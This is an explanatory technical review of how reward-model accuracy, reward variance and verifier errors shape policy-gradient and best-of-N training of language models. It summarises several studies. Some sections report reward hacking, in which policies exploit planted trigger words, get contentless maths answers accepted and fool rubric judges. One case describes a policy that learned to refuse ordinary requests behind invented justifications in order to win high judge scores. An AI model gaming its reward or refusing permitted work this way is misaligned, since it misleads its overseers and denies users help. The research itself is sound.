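Ranking accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders outputs, but policy gradient also depends on how far apart their scores are. An output gains probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. Even if a reward model ranks every pair correctly, the policy learns slowly when the outputs it usually writes all get nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues formalized this in a set of theorems in 2025. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the argument may help explain why Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

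### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the reward variance. For one prompt, it is

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

where both averages run over outputs sampled from the policy. It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent samples. An output that the policy almost never produces hardly affects the variance unless its score is enormous. Multiplying every score by ten makes the variance a hundred times larger and leaves accuracy unchanged, so comparing variances makes sense only for reward models on a common scale.

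Suppose a user asks for a recipe. The policy writes a complete recipe, a partial one or a useless one, each about a third of the time, and almost never writes an abusive reply. Two reward models score these replies as follows.

| Reply | Probability | Gold reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete recipe | about 1/3 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Partial recipe | about 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
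| Useless recipe | about 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Abusive reply | almost 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly. It penalises abuse heavily but gives nearly the same score to all the replies that this policy writes. Model B ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and its one mistake is putting the useless recipe above the partial one.

To compare how fast they improve the policy, give each reply an adjustable number, called a logit, and make its probability p proportional to exp(logit). This is the softmax function, which language models use to turn numbers into probabilities. Policy gradient changes a reply's logit at the rate p × (r − average r), where r is the reply's score. Raising that logit in turn changes the policy's average gold reward at the rate p × (g − average g), where g is the reply's gold reward. Multiplying the two and adding up over all replies gives

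rate of improvement = sum of p² × (r − average r) × (g − average g)

The abusive reply drops out because its squared probability is tiny. For the other three, p² is 1/9, so the initial rates are:

- under A: (0.01 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 + (−0.01) × (−0.5)) ÷ 9 = 0.0011
- under B: (0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × 0 + (−0.2) × (−0.5)) ÷ 9 = 0.044

Gold reward therefore rises 40 times faster at first under B, the less accurate model. B's mistake has little effect because B still scores the complete recipe well above the policy's average and the useless one below it.

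With best-of-2, the ranking reverses. Choosing the better of two samples by A's scores gives an average gold reward of 0.72, against 0.61 with B's. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one for best-of-N.

With enough training and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, both models would lead to the complete recipe nearly every time. With a penalty, the difference between them can be permanent. The best policy under the usual objective gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability × exp(score ÷ λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.05, the average gold reward could rise from 0.5 to almost 1 under B but only to 0.57 under A, because the gaps between A's scores are small relative to λ.

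### What the theorems prove

The main theorem gives a minimum for the time that policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

time ≥ C ÷ (reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance is averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. C depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the penalty, the maximum length of an output and how sensitive the policy's logits are to its weights. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the reward model's own score. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. In the recipe example, B's variance is 2,800 times A's, so the minimum time is about 14 times longer under A.

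Earlier work had shown that the gradient shrinks towards zero when reward variance is low. Learning could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink too, so the gradient stays small for a long time.

The theorem doesn't establish how fast a policy learns when variance is high. C also shrinks with the square of the maximum output length, so for outputs of hundreds of tokens the guaranteed minimum is likely to be far below any real training time. The theorem therefore shows how the minimum training time grows as variance falls, but it can't be used to predict how long a run will take.

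*MMR1* (2025) proves a lower bound for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. The expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, so the paper recommends training more on high-variance prompts. When a verifier only accepts or rejects outputs, the variance is q × (1 − q), where q is the share it accepts. The variance is highest when the verifier accepts half the outputs and zero when it accepts all or none.

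Razin and colleagues' second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which a given improvement takes arbitrarily long. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly but reaches the same improvement within a limited time. Its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible outputs, or 0.2% if there are 1,000.

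The reward model that makes training slow ranks the likely outputs correctly but gives them almost the same score. The one that makes training fast gives a single good output a score of 1 and ranks the rest incorrectly, with scores close to 0. Policy gradient needs only the good output to be identified. Training time with this second model is at most proportional to 1 ÷ the starting probability of the good output, so training can still be slow if the policy rarely writes that output.

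A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so high accuracy is not itself a bad sign. Razin and colleagues also expect accurate reward models to be safer in long training runs, because an inaccurate one can eventually lower the gold reward.

These results all assume exact gradients and vanishingly small training steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The minimum-time theorem covers ordinary language models that write one token at a time, but the comparison of accurate and inaccurate reward models covers only tabular policies, in which every output has its own logit, as in the recipe example. In a language model, outputs share weights, so training on one recipe also changes the probability of similar ones.

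### What per-prompt normalisation changes

GRPO divides each output's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which removes most of the difference between A and B. In a large group with no abusive replies, the complete, partial and useless recipes get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22 under A, and +1.39, −0.93 and −0.46 under B. Gold reward then rises about a third faster under A, the more accurate model.

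When a group has two outputs, normalisation removes the effect of how far apart their rewards are. The higher-scoring output always gets the same positive advantage and the other the same negative one, so the reward model only needs to rank pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly.

Normalisation has limits, though. If every output in a group has the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group, whatever the divisor. If the gaps between scores are as small as the reward model's random errors, dividing by a small number magnifies the errors too. A single extreme output can also make the differences between the others very small after normalisation. In a group with one of each reply, A's advantages are +0.60, +0.58 and +0.55 for the three recipes and −1.73 for the abusive reply, so the policy learns to avoid abuse but learns almost nothing about which recipe is best.

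Multiplying all scores by one constant is a weaker remedy, because it leaves a prompt with small gaps just as far behind the other prompts. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, and it did not change their results. *ReDit* (2025) instead adds random noise to the rewards, citing the same theorems as a reason to raise variance, and reports faster training and better policies. But the theorems concern differences in score between outputs, and independent noise that averages to zero does not change the exact policy gradient when rewards are not normalised. The benefit must therefore have another source, such as breaking ties between outputs in the same group.

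### Testing the theory on language models

Razin and colleagues' main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, as the policy and the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and outputs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept its accuracy perfect but reduced its variance.

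| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each output's score with the average score of the other outputs to the same prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation. As the theory predicts, gold reward rose much more slowly under the shrunken gold reward than under less accurate models. For roughly the first pass through the training prompts, training with an imperfect reward model increased gold reward more than training with the gold reward did. With longer training, gold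 reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

Halfway through the first pass, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations cover only six reward models, and they depend heavily on the one whose rewards were deliberately shrunk a thousandfold. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's outputs, so this experiment cannot show which of the two made them better for training the policy. Standard GRPO normalises rewards per prompt, which would almost completely undo the shrinking, so the slow run is weak evidence about standard GRPO.

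The link between variance and gold reward was weaker in the variations:

| Experiment | Variance and gold reward | Variance plus accuracy and gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.29 |

In the last of the four experiments, the five ordinary reward models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, but their accuracy on the policy's outputs ranged from 57% to 70%. Neither measure predicted the gold reward well. Variance better predicted how fast the reward model's own score rose, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98 across all four experiments. The speed of that rise is closer to what the theory describes, because a fast-rising score improves the policy only if the score tracks quality.

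### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. If the policy in the recipe example wrote all four replies equally often, A's heavy penalty for abuse would add to its variance, and B's variance would be only 1.7 times A's instead of 40 times. If the policy wrote only partial and useless recipes, B's one mistake would affect every reply. Gold reward would then fall at first under B and rise slowly under A.

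Razin and colleagues prove that, for tabular policies, which reward model trains a policy faster can depend on the policy it starts from. They take two good outputs and build one reward model that gives a high score only to the first and another that does so only for the second. A policy that often writes one of these outputs but almost never the other learns quickly from the reward model that favors the output it often writes, and arbitrarily slowly from the other reward model. This holds even if all the policies start with the same average gold reward.

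They then trained several small policies with four public reward models. The largest reward model had 8 billion parameters, but no policy had more than about 3 billion. The increases in gold reward for three of the policies were:

| Reward model | Score on RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
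| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the best policy from the plain Llama model and the worst from the instruction-tuned one. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with all three policies, and its own score rose the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policy. Among the more accurate models, higher variance did not always produce a better policy either. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four, yet its result matched the best.

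Training Pythia-1B using GRPO with two outputs per prompt raised its gold reward by 0.131 under GRM-Gemma-2-2B and by 0.067 under GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Both reward models were 70% accurate on Pythia-1B's outputs, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher variance. Neither accuracy nor variance explains the gap, which could come from differences in the kind of error each reward model makes.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

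*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies a reward model's errors by their effect on policy gradient. The theory again assumes exact gradients, this time for a single prompt and a simple policy that computes each output's logit from a list of features. When outputs share no features, an output's logit changes at the rate probability × (score − average score), as in the recipe example.

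Some reward model errors do little harm. An output that scores below the policy's average loses probability however far below it is, so its exact score usually matters little. The exception is the best output, which the policy needs to find. Errors on very unlikely outputs also have little effect, because the rule multiplies each output's update by its probability. But the longer the training, the less likely an output must be at the start for the proof to guarantee that an error on it is harmless.

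An error can help if it lowers a middling output's score. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best output has a gold reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A middling output has a gold reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad outputs each have a gold reward of −1 and a probability of 15%. The policy's average gold reward is therefore 0 at the start.

If the policy trains on the gold reward itself, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the middling output's rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. As the middling output becomes more likely, every other output becomes less likely, including the best one. Once the policy produces the middling output almost every time, nearly all samples have the same score and learning almost stops.

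Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the middling output a score of −1. The average score falls to −0.9, and only the best output scores above it. In the simulation, the policy then moved directly towards the best output.

A developer who measured reward variance only before training would wrongly expect faster progress under the gold reward here, because its initial variance is 0.82, against 0.19 for the mistaken reward. Training on the gold reward is slow because the variance collapses later, as the policy settles on the middling output.

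Shang and colleagues prove that the extra time spent in such a trap can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out unlikely enough. If the best output starts with probability p, the time is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with the trap and at most proportional to 1/p without it. The ratio of these two proven bounds grows slowly as p falls, increasing by a factor of only about 3 when p becomes a million times smaller.

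The trap also depends on how similarly the policy represents the middling and best outputs. If their features are similar, learning to write one makes the other more likely, and the trap may disappear. If they are very similar, the policy may even need a decent score for the middling output to reach the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, the trap gets worse.

A reward model can do harm by giving a bad output the highest score, which the policy can learn to exploit. A middling score for a bad output can also do harm if the policy already writes that output often. The output can then gain probability and delay learning, just as an output of middling quality can.

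Shang and colleagues tested the trap by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and obeying a harder rule. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the policy to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. With some other pairs, the policy learned both instructions from the half-point reward even though one started out much easier. Per-prompt normalisation did not prevent the trap, because a partly correct output still scores above the average when most outputs are worse.

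### Accuracy measures that account for harm

If some ranking errors are harmless, a test of reward models should not penalise them all equally. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a ranking error when every worse output in the comparison scores below the policy's average. They estimate that average from ten sampled outputs per prompt. In the recipe example, B gives the useless recipe 0.2, which is below its average score of 0.4, so harm-aware accuracy ignores B's only error and gives both models 100%. That is fairer to B, but it still can't show that a policy learns much faster with B than with A.

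They tested the measure by training four policies with 13 reward models each, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Spearman correlations recalculated from their published results, between each kind of accuracy and the increase in gold reward, are:

| Policy | Plain accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Plain accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
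| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.4 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy did better for the two Llama policies and made little or no difference for the others. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant by the usual test, and none of the correlations measured on the training prompts is that high. Another version, which gives more weight to outputs the policy is likely to write, did not help consistently.

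Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy would have picked out the best one for training both Llama policies. Choosing by plain accuracy would have given up 26% of the possible improvement for the larger policy and 18% for the smaller. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have given up 22%, compared with 16% for plain accuracy. For Qwen, the same reward model ranked highest on both measures, and choosing it would have given up 3%.

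Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with the results for three of the four policies. ArmoRM also labelled these test outputs, so a different standard of quality can't explain the negative correlation. For OLMo, the two least accurate reward models on the benchmark produced the two best results, and the most accurate one produced the worst. Shang and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to the difference between the benchmark's prompts and those used in training.

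The choice of gold reward also matters. When Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B replaced ArmoRM and the smaller Llama policy was retrained, the correlation for plain accuracy, recalculated in the same way, was 0.76, and for harm-aware accuracy it was 0.89. The five reward models that trained the best policies all came from the same Skywork series as the new gold reward. Among the other eight, the correlation for plain accuracy was 0.51. Part of the strong result therefore probably arises because a reward model built like the gold reward tends both to agree with it on a test and to train policies that it scores highly.

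The same reward model can improve one policy and harm another. On the training prompts, internlm2-1_8b-reward was 83% accurate, sixth of the 13. It raised OLMo's gold reward by 0.28, more than any other reward model did, but lowered the smaller Llama policy's by 1.95. A GPT-4 judge preferred that Llama policy's answers to those of the untrained version less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy was 85% for both policies, so it was little use for predicting the harm to Llama.

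Shang and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation of reward models "remains an open challenge". They suggest that it is difficult because rankings carry only coarse information about the gold reward, and because benchmarks often lack the prompts and outputs that matter in training. A better formula for accuracy could not fix either problem.

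## How false positives grow when a policy is trained against them

Wrong outputs that the reward model scores very highly can determine the result of steering even if they are rare on the benchmark, because best-of-N selects them and policy gradient training makes them more common.

### A rare error under heavy selection

Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are wrong but score above everything else. Best-of-N returns one of these overrated outputs whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. Suppose also that the policy is right 30% of the time and that the reward model makes no other errors. Best-of-N then returns a right output whenever the sample contains at least one right output and no overrated one:

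success = 0.99^N − 0.69^N

| Samples (N) | Returns an overrated output | Returns a right output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

This reward model ranks the right output above the wrong one in 98.6% of pairs, which would be an excellent benchmark score. It helps a lot at N = 10 but makes the system almost useless at N = 500.

The damage is smaller if the verifier only accepts or rejects. Overrated outputs then get the same score as correct ones, and a system that picks an accepted output at random approaches a success rate of 30 ÷ 31, or 97%, as the number of samples, N, grows. Iyengar proves that false positives reduce such a system's success rate by at most N × the false positive rate. Here that rate is 1 in 70, so with five samples the loss is at most about 7 points. A verifier can therefore look nearly perfect in a trial with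 few samples.

A wrong answer may also do more harm than no answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, 2026) found that when false positives carry a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

Dorner and colleagues work out what determines success under heavy sampling. Their analysis uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of right outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted as the acceptance threshold varies. Heavy sampling corresponds to a threshold so high that the verifier accepts almost nothing, so only the very start of the curve matters. If the curve starts at zero with slope m, and the policy's own accuracy is p, success approaches

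limit = m × p ÷ (m × p + 1 − p)

The slope measures how many times more likely a right output is than a wrong one to get a top score. For a policy that is right 30% of the time, a slope of 10 gives a success rate with a limit of 81%, and a slope of 1 gives no improvement. In the example above, the highest scores all go to wrong outputs, so the slope is 0 and the success rate falls to zero. If some right outputs score above every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

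Results with few samples do not reveal this slope. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can produce the same early results even though success eventually falls to zero with one and reaches 100% with the other. If the ROC curve is concave, success cannot fall, but it may still stop improving at any point.

### Over-optimisation

Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and used them to steer a 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 series. Gold reward first rose and then fell, following two different curves:

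- best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)
- PPO: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α reflects the early improvement, and β reflects how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-N, gold reward peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. Gao and colleagues chose this curve based on results up to N = 1,000, then tested it on an experiment up to N = 60,000.

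A KL penalty worked like stopping the run early. It did not raise the gold reward the policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point.

One result from Gao and colleagues supports choosing reward models by their performance on a test set. Reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs seemed about equally robust to best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data, though Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward models shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they probably made similar kinds of error.

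### How training multiplies an error

Under best-of-N, the overrated outputs remain 1% of what the policy generates, but policy gradient can make them more common. If each training step multiplies the odds of an overrated output by 1.05, its share rises from 1% to 57% after 100 steps and to 99% after 200. The reward model has not changed, so a retest on the original outputs would show the same accuracy.

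Training also makes right outputs more likely, so a false positive does not always displace them. It is most likely to do so on problems the policy cannot solve. Suppose all ten solutions to a hard problem are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake. GRPO gives that solution an advantage of +3.0, about twice the +1.53 that each right solution received in the example of the divisors of 360, because a reward that is rarer within its group produces a larger advantage. If the same trick works on every problem, the policy can learn it on the hard ones and then use it on the easy ones.

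### Random errors and J

The effect of an error on training depends on whether the policy can learn to cause it. The simplest case is a random error, whose chance depends only on whether the output is right. For such errors, one number summarises how informative the verifier is:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Youden's index, J, is the average reward of right outputs minus the average reward of wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that rewards wrong outputs more often than right ones.

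Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how GRPO changes w, the probability that the policy's output is wrong:

rate of change of w = −learning rate × (J ÷ σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other term is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong outputs die out, and noise in the verifier affects only how long this takes. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative it gets steadily worse. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with randomly flipped rewards, accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

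Real runs end after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can still mean a worse policy. Gupta and Joshi report that in this experiment, a J of 0.3 gave a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect verifier. The formula suggests why false positives lower the score more. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, with J at 0.3, σ is 0.24 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.43 if all are false positives, so learning starts about 1.8 times as fast with false negatives.

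In practice, a positive J does not guarantee that training will succeed, even when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards for a randomly chosen share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 with 40% of the rewards flipped, compared with 76% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

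A systematic error depends on some feature of the output, such as its format or a particular word, so the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted random and systematic errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect checker.

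Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. With a checker that accepted answers close to the correct one, almost every output was passing by about step 50. Outputs in the same group then had equal rewards, so accuracy stalled.

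When the checker accepted any output containing a planted word, the policy's final accuracy depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a perfect checker. With "Certainly", the policy opened politely and then reasoned much as before, while with "python" it wrote code that it could not run and made up the result.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive from a perfect checker. It is positive if those outputs tend to be better than the policy's average. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers and found this pattern:

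| Trigger at the start of training | Its outputs are better than average | Its outputs are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger can spread, and accuracy stalls | The trigger fades, with little effect |

So a rare error can disappear on its own if right answers earn rewards more reliably. J does not capture this. The checkers with planted words accepted every right answer, so their J could never be negative, yet one of them caused a collapse.

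A checker with a lower initial false positive rate can also produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues made the checker that accepted close answers stricter by accepting them only on one side of the true value. This lowered the false positive rate at the start but made the final policy worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards now pushed the policy to always overestimate or always underestimate.

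Using a perfect checker every tenth step largely fixed the runs that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These errors were artificial and the task was simple. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to realistic judges by planting known biases in a language model judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Chance also matters. In another experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained ten times against the same judge collapsed in five of the runs.

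### More accurate maths verifiers that failed in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based checkers with model-based verifiers, first on a fixed test and then in training. The test had 8,000 solutions to maths problems, which GPT-4o labelled by comparing them with reference answers. On solutions from a strong reasoning model, over 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected about 14% of right answers. They rejected a larger share when the solver was stronger, because harder problems have answers that can be written in more ways.

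The obvious remedy is to have a language model recheck whatever the rules reject. Huang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, both as released and after fine-tuning it as a verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using the rules combined with each version, and later added a run with xVerify-3B, a verifier that outputs a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

| Verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Policy, six maths tests | Policy, AIME 2024 | Exploited |
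|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 | 15.3 | No |
| Rules, then the 1.5B model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 | 20.4 | No |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned 1.5B model | 73% | 62% | 55.6 | 17.8 | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | – | 21.7 | No |

The two accuracy columns cover only answers that the rules had rejected. Fine-tuning improved both measures for the 1.5B verifier but made the policy trained against it worse. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same outputs fell. The policy had learned to produce answers with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted. The scores in the table come from the best checkpoint, so they don't show the collapse that followed. On a second training set, the policy scored 58.7 with the original 1.5B verifier and 55.5 with the fine-tuned one.

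xVerify-3B was the most accurate of these models, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, so accuracy was not harmful in itself. Huang and colleagues attribute its resistance to the fact that it gives a verdict directly. Misleading text has more opportunity to steer a model that writes out its reasoning first. The explanation is plausible, but xVerify-3B is also twice the size of the exploited verifier and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

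Huang and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer. One general model accepted the most effective kind 78% of the time, while xVerify-3B accepted about 1% or fewer of the attacks in each of the main categories. Larger models were usually harder to fool. The original 1.5B model accepted over 20% of several kinds of attack, yet the policy never exploited this flaw. They suggest that the policy was too weak to find it. If so, a verifier that is safe for one policy may fail with a stronger one.

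### Judges that reason before scoring

Tasks without reference answers give the policy more room to mislead the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers measured each one's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, and then used the smaller judges to train policies.

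| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose throughout |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose throughout |

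Agreement did not predict which policies the gold judge would score highly. The gold judge gave high scores to policies trained against the 4B reasoning judge, which had the lowest agreement in the table, but not to those trained against the 14B judge with written criteria, which had the highest. Making the non-reasoning judges larger delayed the collapse without preventing it, so a short run could have ended before it appeared.

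The rising scores were a false positive. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy refused ordinary requests and surrounded each refusal with invented justifications. These justifications led the gold judge to score the refusals highly, and rewriting its instructions to warn against this did not help. The reasoning judge had learned to reason like the gold judge and apparently shared this weakness, which the policy learned to exploit.

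The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard v2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, above Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Hu and colleagues found their largest differences between policies on this test. Nothing suggests that their policies used such tricks, but we cannot rule it out from the benchmark score alone.

### Wrong credit under a weak judge

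Many developers now score open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts. On the starting policy's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

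Under the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected, measured every 25 steps, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

These percentages cover only newly credited criteria, so they do not mean that 65% of all credit was wrong. The share could also rise because the policy ran out of genuine improvements, leaving mostly errors among the new credits. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The score of the policy trained with the strong judge was still rising at the end.

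Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They credited criteria that an answer only partly met, read claims into the answer that it never made, or accepted something related in place of what the criterion required.

In this experiment, the more accurate judge trained the better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from another study, in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. As with preference reward models, large differences in accuracy seem to predict policy quality better than small ones do.

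The strong judge could not make up for a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that judges who saw the answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, as the rubrics required, but less accurate and less concise.

### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, argue that verifiers with many errors can still train good policies. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed all the test results for a group of eight programs together. At error rates up to 20%, the final policy scored within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached with correct rewards. It lost 2 points at 30% and much more at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at rates up to 30%, and at 20% the true loss could be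 almost 3 points.

The policy can still learn despite these errors because each one reverses every advantage in a group. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − 2e) times the correct one. At an error rate of 20%, the policy still receives 60% of the correct signal on average, and the errors don't push it in any consistent direction.

The same error rate did more harm when errors affected programs individually rather than in whole groups. At 10%, reversing whole groups left the final score at 88.3, compared with 88.4 for correct rewards at the same step. Reversing all the results for individual programs lowered it to 86.3, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 85.2. One likely reason is that when all eight programs in a group fail, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards, while reversing one program's results gives it a large, undeserved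 advantage.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the contrast fits the difference between random errors and errors that a policy can exploit. Plesner and colleagues state that the random errors in their experiments do not represent persistent blind spots and that they have not established a safe level of accuracy.

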